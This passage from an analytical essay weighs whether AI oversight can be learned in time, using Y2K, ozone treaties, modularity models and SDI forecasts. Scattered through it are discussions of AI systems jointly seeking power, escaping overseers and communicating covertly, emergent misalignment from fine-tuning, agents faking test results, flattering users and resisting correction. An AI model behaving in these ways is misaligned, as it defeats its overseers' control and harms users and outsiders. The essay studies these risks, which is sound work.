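| Coordination | Several systems work together | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and prevent hidden communication |
| Short-term correlation | Several systems seek power separately within a short period | Hard to prevent, since blocking communication is not enough |
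| Long-term correlation | Several systems seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks that people might be able to prevent a takeover by a single AI system, and that they should try. But they may need AI to defend themselves. For example, stopping a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent security system. The more people use AI systems to restrain other AI systems, the more power those systems hold collectively, so preventing a takeover by one system can make a joint takeover possible. People could reduce this dependence by using tools whose behaviour they can verify, or AI that answers questions without pursuing goals. They could also monitor how AI systems communicate, although Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

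Systems that never communicate could still act at about the same time. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one system's revolt might prompt others to join in. The time between failures matters because people need it to recover. If one system escapes in January and another in July, people may have contained the first before the second gets out, but they might not be able to contain both if they escape in the same week.

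Developers may not recognise a critical try when they make it, because each new model might be only somewhat more likely than the last to succeed in a takeover, with no clear point at which AI gains the advantage. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that people could lose control before any AI system had such an advantage, if more capable AI led them to give up meaningful control step by step.

Yudkowsky argues that using several superintelligences to keep one another in check would be part of the same critical try, because nobody would be left to set up a better scheme if it failed. He also expects the systems to find that they gain more by cooperating with each other than by protecting people. He is right that the whole scheme would get only one real trial, but it could still make failure much less likely, and developers could test parts of it on weaker systems.

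### How the risk adds up

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next and a well-aligned generation may still produce a misaligned successor. Even a small risk on each try adds up. If each try has an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Kokotajlo's own figures are worse. He guesses that people would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving a single critical try if their only problem were the usual overoptimism. Two such tries would reduce that chance to 44%. After also accounting for poor understanding, secrecy and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure under current plans at roughly 80 to 90%. His overall estimate of the danger is lower because governments might agree on rules in time. These are one forecaster's judgements,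 and he says he has no good way to calculate them.

People can raise their chance of surviving every try above the 60% if they learn enough to make each try safer than the last. The table gives this chance, assuming that the first try carries a 5% risk and the tries are independent.

| How the risk changes | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
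| Is 5% divided by the number of the try | 86% | 77% | 69% |
| Halves after each try | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the chance of survival keeps falling toward zero, even though the risk per try shrinks steadily and is only 0.5% by the tenth. Each time the number of tries doubles, the sum of their risks grows by about 3.5 percentage points, so it grows without limit. In the last row, the risks add up to at most 10%, however many tries there are. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that, in general, if the tries never end, the risk of the nth try has to shrink faster than 1/n for survival to remain possible.

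If people face only ten critical tries, the initial risk matters more than how fast the risk falls. In the last row, half of the total risk comes from the first try. Most of the useful learning would therefore have to happen before any critical try, on systems that people could still correct.

People learn little about how risky critical tries are by surviving them. After surviving ten, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of disaster had been below about 26% each time. If the risk were one in five on each try, they would still survive all ten about 11% of the time, and might then decide that the method was safe.

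Assuming independence may overstate the total risk. Suppose the 5% stands for doubt about one underlying fact, such as whether ordinary training produces schemers at all. If it doesn't, all ten tries are safe, so the chance of surviving all ten is 95%. The actual chance is probably between 60% and 95%, because some doubts apply to every model and others arise from changes in a particular one.

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both think a sufficiently capable and well-aligned system could reliably align its successors, after which people would no longer face a new gamble with each generation. To reduce the risk before then, Kokotajlo suggests that developers rehearse a situation so realistically that the real one is no longer a first attempt, or add enough monitoring and backup systems that a failure would not be catastrophic. He also suggests paying AI systems so that they have less to gain from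 a revolt.

### How well the lessons carry over

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky's defenders accused of misreading him, accepts that there will be critical tries. He expects work on weaker systems to lower the risk substantially, depending on how long people have those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the systems are to later ones. He thinks Yudkowsky's essay does not help resolve this disagreement. A defender of the essay replies that Yudkowsky has always asked whether people will learn *enough*. Both sides accept that earlier work teaches something, but they disagree about how many of its lessons will still apply when a failure would be irretrievable.

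Small satellites are a rough guide to when experience carries over. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay writes that until about 2009, roughly half of all CubeSats, tiny satellites often built by universities, never made contact after launch or stopped working within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. The engineer attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to universities that bought parts that had already flown. Mars Observer also used parts with a good record, but in conditions in which they had never been used. A good record is therefore most useful when both the design and the conditions stay the same, and with AI both keep changing.

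*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* raises a similar doubt about theory, because theorists too have only observed a world without superintelligence. It recommends predicting what will happen when a model gains a particular ability and testing the prediction method on past models, so that researchers could build a record of how often they are right. It also recommends taking smaller steps and strengthening society's defences, so that lessons from existing models don't have to generalise as far.

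Researchers could measure part of this now by taking a safety method developed on a 2024 model, predicting how well it will work unchanged on models from 2025 and 2026, and then testing it. If its success declined steadily as the models became more capable, they could estimate when it would become unreliable. A sudden collapse that nobody had predicted would support Yudkowsky. Accurate predictions over ever longer gaps would support Christiano's view that people can learn a lot beforehand. Researchers would also have to report the methods that failed, since a record of only the surviving methods would look too good.

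All of these comparisons would use models that cannot take over, so they would leave out the change that worries Yudkowsky most. Researchers could get closer to it by giving a model what looks like a real chance to escape its overseers, but the result would mean little if the model realised the chance was fake. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in methods for reading a model's internal workings, which might reveal a plan before the model acts on it. A commenter objects that a company might catch one dangerous model this way and still continue for fear of its competitors, as the French command did after its war games.

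## Understanding, separable parts and someone willing to pay

The five main predictors leave out three advantages that have made past problems easier: knowing the cause of a fault, being able to change one part of a design without disturbing the rest, and having a strong enough reason to act on a test result. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its model but carries on for fear of its competitors lacks the third.

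### A fault that everyone understood

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive computer storage by writing years with two digits, and many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. A program that subtracts two-digit years to work out ages would give the age of someone born in 1965 as 34 in 1999 and minus 65 in 2000. Some programs failed early. In 1992 an American woman aged 104 was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had stored her birth year as "88". By the late 1990s many people feared that power, banking and air traffic control would all fail at midnight on 31 December 1999.

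Few feared problems have had as simple a cause as Y2K (short for "year 2000"). *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) explains the repairs, which Thomas helped to lead at the consultancy Deloitte. Programmers could expand every year to four digits, or keep two digits and add a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and anything higher as the 1900s. To test a system, they only had to set its clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out.

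Programmers understood the fault but didn't know where it was. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas met 60 IT directors from one large British group, and none was confident that they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors. But since the fault took much the same form everywhere, specialists could write software to look for it. Repairs cost one to two dollars per line of code in 1996, and people expected the price to pass four dollars as programmers became scarce, but it fell to a few cents.

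The owners of the systems also had strong reasons to pay. A shop whose tills failed would lose its own sales, auditors wanted evidence that companies could keep trading, and Visa prepared to fine banks whose card machines were not ready. Nobody could postpone the deadline. Thomas gives a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor. Young's *Reflection on Y2K* puts the US government's spending alone at $8.34 billion.

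### Whether the repairs were necessary

Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began, and the economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points out that Italy started late and repaired only critical systems, yet had no serious trouble. Most small businesses seem to have waited for failures and then fixed them. Consultants had predicted that about a third of the failures would come during 1999, but no critical system was reported to have failed that year, which was an early sign that the fear was exaggerated. Quiggin would have repaired the critical systems in advance and fixed the others only after they failed.

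Thomas replies that programmers found and corrected thousands of real errors, including one that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Some errors they missed did harm. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome because a program miscalculated their ages. He thinks countries that started late were rescued by tools and corrected products that others had paid for. Quiggin answers that Australia could have waited too, although somebody had to go first.

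Spending figures that Thomas reproduces weaken the Italian comparison. Italy spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, while the United States spent $195 per line. The number of lines is a rough measure of how many digital systems a country has. Italy's spending per line was about half the American figure, which suggests that richer countries could have spent much less, but not that they could have ignored the fault.

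The Y2K fault in business software was real and people repaired it, but the feared collapse of lifts, vehicles and factory controls was mostly imaginary. Quiggin argues that a device that depended on the right date would have failed whenever someone changed its battery. Thomas cites a test that supports him, in which the food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found a date fault in only about three. Only the business software is evidence that a known cause makes a problem tractable, and the owners' money and the fixed deadline also helped there.

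### What researchers can see inside a model

Overseers know in general how reward hacking arises, but they can't search a network's weights for it the way programmers searched code for dates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy, which had recipes but no chemistry to explain them.

*Interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a network has learned and how it reaches its answers. One obstacle is that a single unit often takes part in many unrelated patterns, so watching units one at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to describe the activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that this worked on models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

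The explanations are still far from complete. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that their method of tracing a model's steps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The same month, Google DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

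*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field with cases where it led to better systems. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of inspecting an image-recognition network to find a more accurate design. That success improved what a network could do, which anyone could confirm by counting its mistakes, but overseers need help with faults that such a count doesn't reveal. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer. In November 2026 they still considered it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that ordinary tests miss. They also warn that a partial or wrong explanation can create false confidence.

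### Why linked parts slow improvement

Y2K would have been cheaper to fix if programmers had kept the handling of dates in one place. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, made this point, saying that people could easily have changed how dates were stored if programs had been built from well-separated parts. In practice, expanding the year to four digits often meant changing programs, files and databases together, along with other companies' systems that exchanged data with them.

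McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how much such links should slow progress. They imagine a technology made of many components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components in all, counting itself. At each attempt an inventor picks a component at random, and all d affected components get new costs, also at random. The inventor keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. In the long run, the total cost c after t attempts follows

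c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance that a random new version costs less than some small amount x is proportional to x^γ, so cheap versions are rarer when γ is large.

Suppose γ is 1. If every component is independent (d = 1), cost falls in proportion to 1/t. If three components change together (d = 3), cost falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/∛t.

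| Components that change together | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

The difference comes from how quickly improvements become rare. Once the cost of an independent component has halved, a random new version is half as likely to be cheaper. With three linked components, the new costs must be low in combination, so halving the total cost makes a further improvement only an eighth as likely.

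The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of components, so a machine with thousands of parts can improve quickly if few of them depend on each other. When some parts have more links than others, the part that improves slowest eventually accounts for most of the cost. Progress then stalls for long periods between sudden advances.

In many industries cost falls by about 20% each time total production doubles, which fits γd = 3. This is weak support, because three linked components of ordinary difficulty would give the same curve as one independent but difficult component, and γ is hard to measure separately. McNerney and colleagues also assume that inventors try changes at random, whereas engineers use what they know. They propose testing the formula by comparing engineers' maps of how each technology's parts depend on each other with the technology's cost history. Until the formula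 passes such a test, it explains why linked parts hinder trial and error but can't be trusted to forecast by how much.

### Small units and large ones

David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of regulating a technology either too early or too late, looked for technologies that people could still correct after finding a mistake. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his signs of an inflexible technology: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, the American space shuttle and large irrigation schemes. He preferred systems made of many small units, even if they lost some economies of scale, because people can find and undo a mistake before they have spent too much on it.

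*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. These are some of its 23 project types.

| Project type | Number of projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
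| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the ranking by modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit, the solar cell, whereas builders design most nuclear plants for a particular site. Their statistical test of this is unconvincing. They had no measure of modularity, so they classed solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines as fully modular. These four types also had the smallest overruns, so the modular group was bound to do better than the rest.

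The ranking itself is more reliable. Researchers at Boston University, using separate data on energy projects, found that nuclear plants went over budget by 102.5% on average. *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that they ranked solar as the least risky investment. But an overrun shows how badly planners estimated a cost, not whether engineers solved the problem, since expensive nuclear plants still produce electricity.

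Separability doesn't fully explain the speed of improvement either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that solar panels became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. In the 1930s, the labour needed to build an aircraft also fell by about 20% with each doubling, even though an aircraft's parts depend closely on one another.

A large AI model has most of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility during its long and expensive training. After training, it is more flexible than a power station, because a developer who keeps the earlier version can go back to it. Going back becomes harder once other people's products and work depend on the new version.

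### Changing one behaviour of a network

Developers usually correct a single behaviour by *fine-tuning* the finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If a network had separable parts, training it on a narrow task would change only the behaviour related to that task. But in 2025 researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

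Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It also follows training on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of activity patterns that the model already had before fine-tuning and that four unrelated subjects shared. Removing these patterns from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Much like the Y2K bug, the problem has a specific cause that people can find and remove. However, blocking the same patterns in the weight updates barely reduced misalignment, to 26.6%. The network seems to have a separable part, but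 developers can't isolate it just by restricting how training changes the weights.

Other results suggest caution. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in answer length. They also found that some previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

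The damage is also uneven. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and finds that models with the same overall rate can have quite different faults. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. If that finding holds up, developers could concentrate their tests on the behaviours most likely to change.

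The harmful examples in these experiments were deliberate, but harmless training may also have side effects. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshop papers, describes a proof by Bakman and colleagues that no fixed set of tests on a model's outputs can guarantee its behaviour after the next update. The proof shows that a model can pass every safety test and become severely misaligned after one harmless step of training, but it does not show that this is common.

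In McNerney and colleagues' terms, d seems to be large for at least some repairs to a network, so developers have to retest far more than the behaviour they meant to change. The comparison is loose, since faults don't add up the way costs do. Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping safeguards outside the network, because they can then change an agent's permissions or replace a separate monitor without retraining the agent.

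### How industry replaced the chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could break down the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody found a way to make CFCs harmless, so the engineering problem was to find substitutes that did the same jobs.

Chemists could soon name a couple of dozen candidates. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the case, describes what followed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). In 1979 the chemical company DuPont reported that substitutes were possible in principle, but all had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. The threat of strict regulation then receded, and within a year DuPont and its competitors stopped looking. When the threat returned in 1986, DuPont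 repeated its earlier assessment because it had done no more research.

In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. The companies protested but expanded their research, and the important advances began in early 1988. Within about a decade CFC production and use had fallen by more than 80%. Many American industries made the change faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefit than expected, according to the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States*.

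Patents mentioning substitutes rose gradually after the treaty, which is evidence against some writers' claim that the companies supported it because they already had substitutes. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compared 14 substitute molecules with similar ones unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. A different statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

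The pause after 1980 makes the CFC case unusually good evidence about incentives. The candidate molecules and the main companies were the same in 1980 and 1988, but the companies did the research only when they expected to lose the right to sell CFCs. The science had also changed, because researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and attributed it to CFCs in 1988. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for substitutes that consumers never encountered, so public pressure on brands is probably not the main explanation. The incentive would have achieved much less if chemists had not known which molecules to investigate.

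### Who pays when oversight fails

The owners of faulty computers stood to lose their own money, whereas a thinner ozone layer harmed everyone and cost CFC makers little until governments intervened. Some faults in AI systems also cost the owner money, while others mostly harm other people.

| Fault | Who bears the loss first | Developer's commercial reason to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes code that passes its tests but doesn't work | The paying customer | Strong, once customers notice |
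| A chatbot flatters its users | The user, who may enjoy it | Weak, and fixing it may make the product less popular |
| An agent attacks an outsider's computers | The outsider | Depends on the courts, regulators and publicity |
| A model would resist correction if it could | Nobody at first, then possibly everyone | Weak until there is an incident |

Developers therefore have the strongest commercial incentive to correct faults that customers can see. This helps explain Christiano's worry that companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment. Correcting these faults can also help with alignment, since a model that stops faking test results for customers may become easier to oversee. But a developer could satisfy its customers completely without correcting the last fault in the table.

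Governments can move the loss back to the developer, as the American government did when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Y2K suggests lawsuits would work best for simple faults. Quiggin explains that companies feared American juries because anyone could understand the date fault and a complete repair existed, so a company that had ignored it would have had no excuse. He adds that nobody risked blame for spending too much. A jury would find it much harder to decide whether a developer had neglected a tendency that experts can't reliably detect.

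The ozone treaty also applied to competitors, and it restricted trade with countries that didn't join. A company that paid for new chemicals therefore didn't have to fear losing its customers to one that kept selling CFCs. An AI developer that slows down alone to improve its oversight has no such protection against competitors that don't slow down.

AI agents also lack an obvious substitute of the kind chemists had for CFCs. A company could use AI only where software can verify the results, or use models that answer questions without pursuing goals, but neither option would do everything that customers want from an agent. Governments could measure CFCs in tonnes, but a model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test. If a law required a low rate, developers could comply by training their models to pass that test without removing the tendency to cheat.

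## Whether the predictors have predicted anything

Each predictor fits some past cases well. Incentives fit the replacement of CFCs, and step size fits the bridges that fell. But the people who offered these explanations already knew how the cases had ended. The predictors can help with an open problem such as AI oversight only if people can use them to predict outcomes in advance more accurately than chance.

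### Why it is easy to fit the past

Most arguments about feared problems use only a handful of cases, so a feature can match the outcomes by chance. The writers on progress, risk and AI name ten helpful features between them. Suppose none of these had any effect, and each was present or absent in a given case as if by coin toss. With two solved problems and two unsolved ones, a particular feature would be present in both successes and absent from both failures one time in 16. The chance that at least one of the ten would fit this pattern is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. With three cases of each kind, the chance is about 15%, and with ten of each, about one in 100,000.

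Those cases are also famous. Writers choose Apollo, Chernobyl and Y2K because readers know them, and readers know them because something dramatic happened or nearly everyone expected it to. Hardly anyone writes about difficult problems that engineers solved on schedule or quietly abandoned.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people score the features. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, and that many people in the 1970s thought its risks could not be analyzed by normal methods. Parson, who knew how few people reactors had killed by 2016, credits the backup systems and the small number of competent operators. Reactors already had both in the 1970s. If the record had been worse, a historian could have blamed the complexity of the plants and the rarity of serious accidents, which make the risks hard to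 study. Collingridge was also partly right, since nuclear plants have been expensive and slow to change. Whether his forecast failed depends on whether success means few deaths or a technology that people can afford and correct.

Successful prevention can look like a false alarm, as the argument over Y2K showed. Suppose engineers removed 40 real dangers and failed to remove 20, a success rate of 67%. If historians mistook half of the successes for false alarms and left them out, the rate would appear to be 50%. If they instead counted 20 imaginary dangers as solved, it would appear to be 75%.

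Helpful features also tend to occur together. Morone and Woodhouse found, for instance, that gene splicing was easier than nuclear power both to contain and to test, so comparing the two can't show which advantage mattered. Driverless cars are more informative, because nobody could prove them safe in advance but each failure harmed only a few people. Their good record so far suggests that survivable failures can help even where testing is inadequate.

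Finally, nobody could have recorded a failure that wiped out humanity. If each of 20 dangerous technologies had a 1% chance of killing everyone, people would survive all 20 about 82% of the time, compared with about 12% if each chance were 10%. In both cases the survivors' history books would list no such failures. Historians can study near misses instead, but they have to judge how close each one came to catastrophe.

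### Parnas and missile defence

Forecasts made before the outcome avoid many of these problems. One of the most detailed is about software. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was to use sensors and weapons, some in space, to shoot down Soviet missiles in an attack. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising the programme on computing but resigned in June 1985.

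In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy because it would have six characteristics, most of which closely match the predictors. He didn't object to military research, and had done a good deal of it himself.

| Characteristic of the software | Consequence, according to Parnas | Related predictor |
|---|---|---|
| It must recognise missiles and decoys whose behaviour the enemy can change on the day | Subtle but fatal errors are likely | No opponent |
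| The enemy may disable an unpredictable part of the network | Backup methods fail, because they need rare and independent faults | No opponent |
| Nobody can test it under realistic conditions | No knowledgeable person would have much faith in it | Cheap and safe tests |
| The war would be over too quickly for repairs | Programmers can't correct faults that appear in use | Fast feedback; survivable failures |
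| It must meet strict deadlines with an unknown amount of work | Programmers can't plan for the worst case | Processes slow enough for people to react |
| It would be the largest software project ever, with parts that change independently | Errors multiply and corrections become harder | Small steps; separable parts |

Parnas described programming as a craft of trial and error. Programmers spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and military programmers keep correcting it after delivery. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile shield would not allow this kind of trial and error. It also lacked a working core, since nobody had experience building such a system.

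He did not expect mathematical proof to make up for the missing tests. The programs he had seen proved correct were under 500 lines long, and nobody could write a reliable specification of the shield. Researchers have since proved the correctness of much longer programs, including an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines in 2009, and computers can now check far longer proofs. But a proof still shows only that a program meets its specification, and the enemy's behaviour remains as hard to specify as it was in 1985.

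Parnas wrote that he didn't expect 20 years of research to change his conclusion. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) also warned that reliable software for the task might be impossible. Some other computer scientists thought a determined effort would probably succeed, so the forecast was disputed at the time.

The United States never built the shield. In 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the government dropped the original plan and turned to defences against much smaller attacks. Wordyard (2007), a blog, described the record of building and testing even these as full of failures that would not have surprised Parnas. Some of the failures had nothing to do with software. For example, the military mounted a huge radar on a converted oil rig, then did not dare to move it from Hawaii to Alaska's Aleutian Islands in case it broke up on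 the way. A later column in Communications of the ACM concluded that all of Parnas's arguments still applied to missile defence.

These events are consistent with the forecast but don't fully test it. Nobody completed the software, so it was never tested in battle, and the end of the Cold War, the cost and the immature weapons might have stopped the programme anyway. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) also made a narrower claim, that people would never trust the shield because they could not verify it by using it. This could be true even of a shield that would have worked.

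All six of his reasons pointed towards failure, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. Israel's Iron Dome, which has shot down thousands of short-range rockets since 2011, helps a little to separate them. It also faces an opponent and has only seconds to respond. But it gets frequent use, a rocket that gets through usually kills few people, and engineers can improve the software between attacks. This suggests that realistic trials and the chance to fix faults can outweigh an opponent and a tight deadline. However, short-range rockets are also much easier to hit than nuclear missiles with decoys.

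### Ozone and the climate, seen from the mid-1980s

Morone and Woodhouse wrote about ozone loss and greenhouse warming before governments had agreed to limit either. On ozone, even the size of the danger was uncertain. The US National Research Council estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the ozone layer. It lowered this estimate to 6–12% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1983. By 1985, new research from Harvard suggested the loss could be about 15%.

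The falling estimates had seemed trustworthy because the computer models included about 200 chemical reactions, more than twice as many as in 1974. But the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which destroy ozone over Antarctica every spring. Scientists discovered the resulting ozone hole by measuring ozone levels. Nobody will ever be able to test the estimates of global loss against observations, because governments restricted CFCs first.

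Morone and Woodhouse called international action to protect the ozone layer necessary but "improbable", because no country could do much alone and countries had different reasons to act. They also expected industries to resist and governments to put off decisions while waiting for better evidence. Yet governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industry found substitutes for the chemicals that deplete ozone, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. In 2022 a scientific panel supported by the UN expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

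They were pessimistic about greenhouse warming for the same reasons and a few others. Modern life depended on fossil fuels, some regions might benefit from a warmer climate, and scientists could not say whether doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 °C or 4.5 °C. They suspected that "fundamental obstacles" would prevent effective action for the foreseeable future. Governments later signed several climate treaties, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 80% since 1985. The UN's climate panel did not substantially narrow the range of expected warming until 2021.

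Morone and Woodhouse were wrong about ozone and largely right about the climate. They ranked the two problems correctly, because they expected people to find it much harder to give up fossil fuels than spray cans, but a random guess would have had an even chance of getting the order right.

Two other forecasts did worse. Butler and Finelli expected more air disasters caused by software that nobody could test thoroughly, but flying became safer. In 2008, Sarewitz and Nelson used their three rules to recommend research on removing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Over the following decade, the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90%. In 2024, the world's direct air capture facilities could remove only tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with emissions of more than 35 billion tonnes.

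The failure may lie in how they applied the rules. Solar cells already had a standardised technical core that engineers could improve, which was the third rule's condition for rapid progress. Someone else could therefore have used the same rules in 2008 to recommend solar power. If two careful people can get opposite forecasts from the same list of features, the list needs instructions for scoring and weighing each feature before anyone can test it.

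### What regulation was expected to cost

A few well-known forecasts can't show how often feared problems turn out to be easier than expected. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from environmental and workplace rules, because American agencies have to estimate the cost of major rules in advance. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later studies of the actual costs of 28 rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

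An earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), gives more detail about 25 rules. An estimate counted as accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it or within the agency's margin of error.

| What agencies estimated | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
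| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Some of these surprises were real technical successes. Planners had assumed that equipment for cleaning power-station smoke would remove 80 to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but it removed about 95%. Officials expected a limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers found ways to avoid the contamination and had to destroy only three.

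But a rule's total cost can also be lower than predicted because people did less than the rule required. Steelmakers spent much less than expected on protecting workers at coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. A vehicle inspection programme cost slightly more per repair than officials had expected, and the repairs cut pollution by far less than predicted. For rules from the two main federal agencies, estimates of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high.

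One feature that people could observe in advance, the use of economic incentives, did seem to matter. Eight of the 25 rules used them, for example through tradable permits, and agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight. Companies under such rules can choose their own methods and keep what they save, so they have a reason to look for cheaper methods. This supports the idea that problems become easier when people have a strong incentive to solve them. The evidence is limited, though, because Harrington and colleagues could include only rules whose actual costs someone had studied, and economists particularly like to study incentives.

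Simpson (2011) points out in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that even frequent overestimates don't prove bias. Suppose a rule has a three-in-four chance of costing $60 million and a one-in-four chance of costing $220 million. An agency that always predicted the average, $100 million, would be too high three times out of four. Its ratio of predicted to actual cost would average about 1.36, even though its predictions were unbiased.

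Simpson therefore tested for bias differently, by fitting a line to the predicted and actual costs of 18 rules. The result was consistent with estimates that were right on average, but 18 cases were too few to rule out a moderate bias. The data showed more clearly that individual estimates were often far off. Simpson also describes a 2005 government review in which 16 of 40 estimates were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. That review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so the two studies don't provide independent support.

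Better data have been slow to arrive. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major environmental rules. Most of the studies described how companies had complied, but only some gave details of the cost per unit.

These studies give some reason to discount predictions that a safety measure will be ruinously expensive. They are much weaker evidence about whether people can solve a problem that has no known solution, because agencies usually issue a rule only after identifying some way to comply. Agencies probably never issued rules that seemed impossible to meet, so those rules would be missing from the data. Cost estimates for large engineering projects, by contrast, tend to be too low, as with nuclear plants that cost more than twice their budgets. Harrington and colleagues found it puzzling that new technology should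 make regulation cheaper than expected but not public projects.

### How features combine

Even reliable predictors would not give a forecast unless people knew how to combine them. Suppose a problem has five helpful conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of holding. The chance of success then depends heavily on how many are necessary.

| Conditions needed for success | Chance of success |
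|---|---|
| All five | 33% |
| At least four | 74% |
| At least three | 94% |
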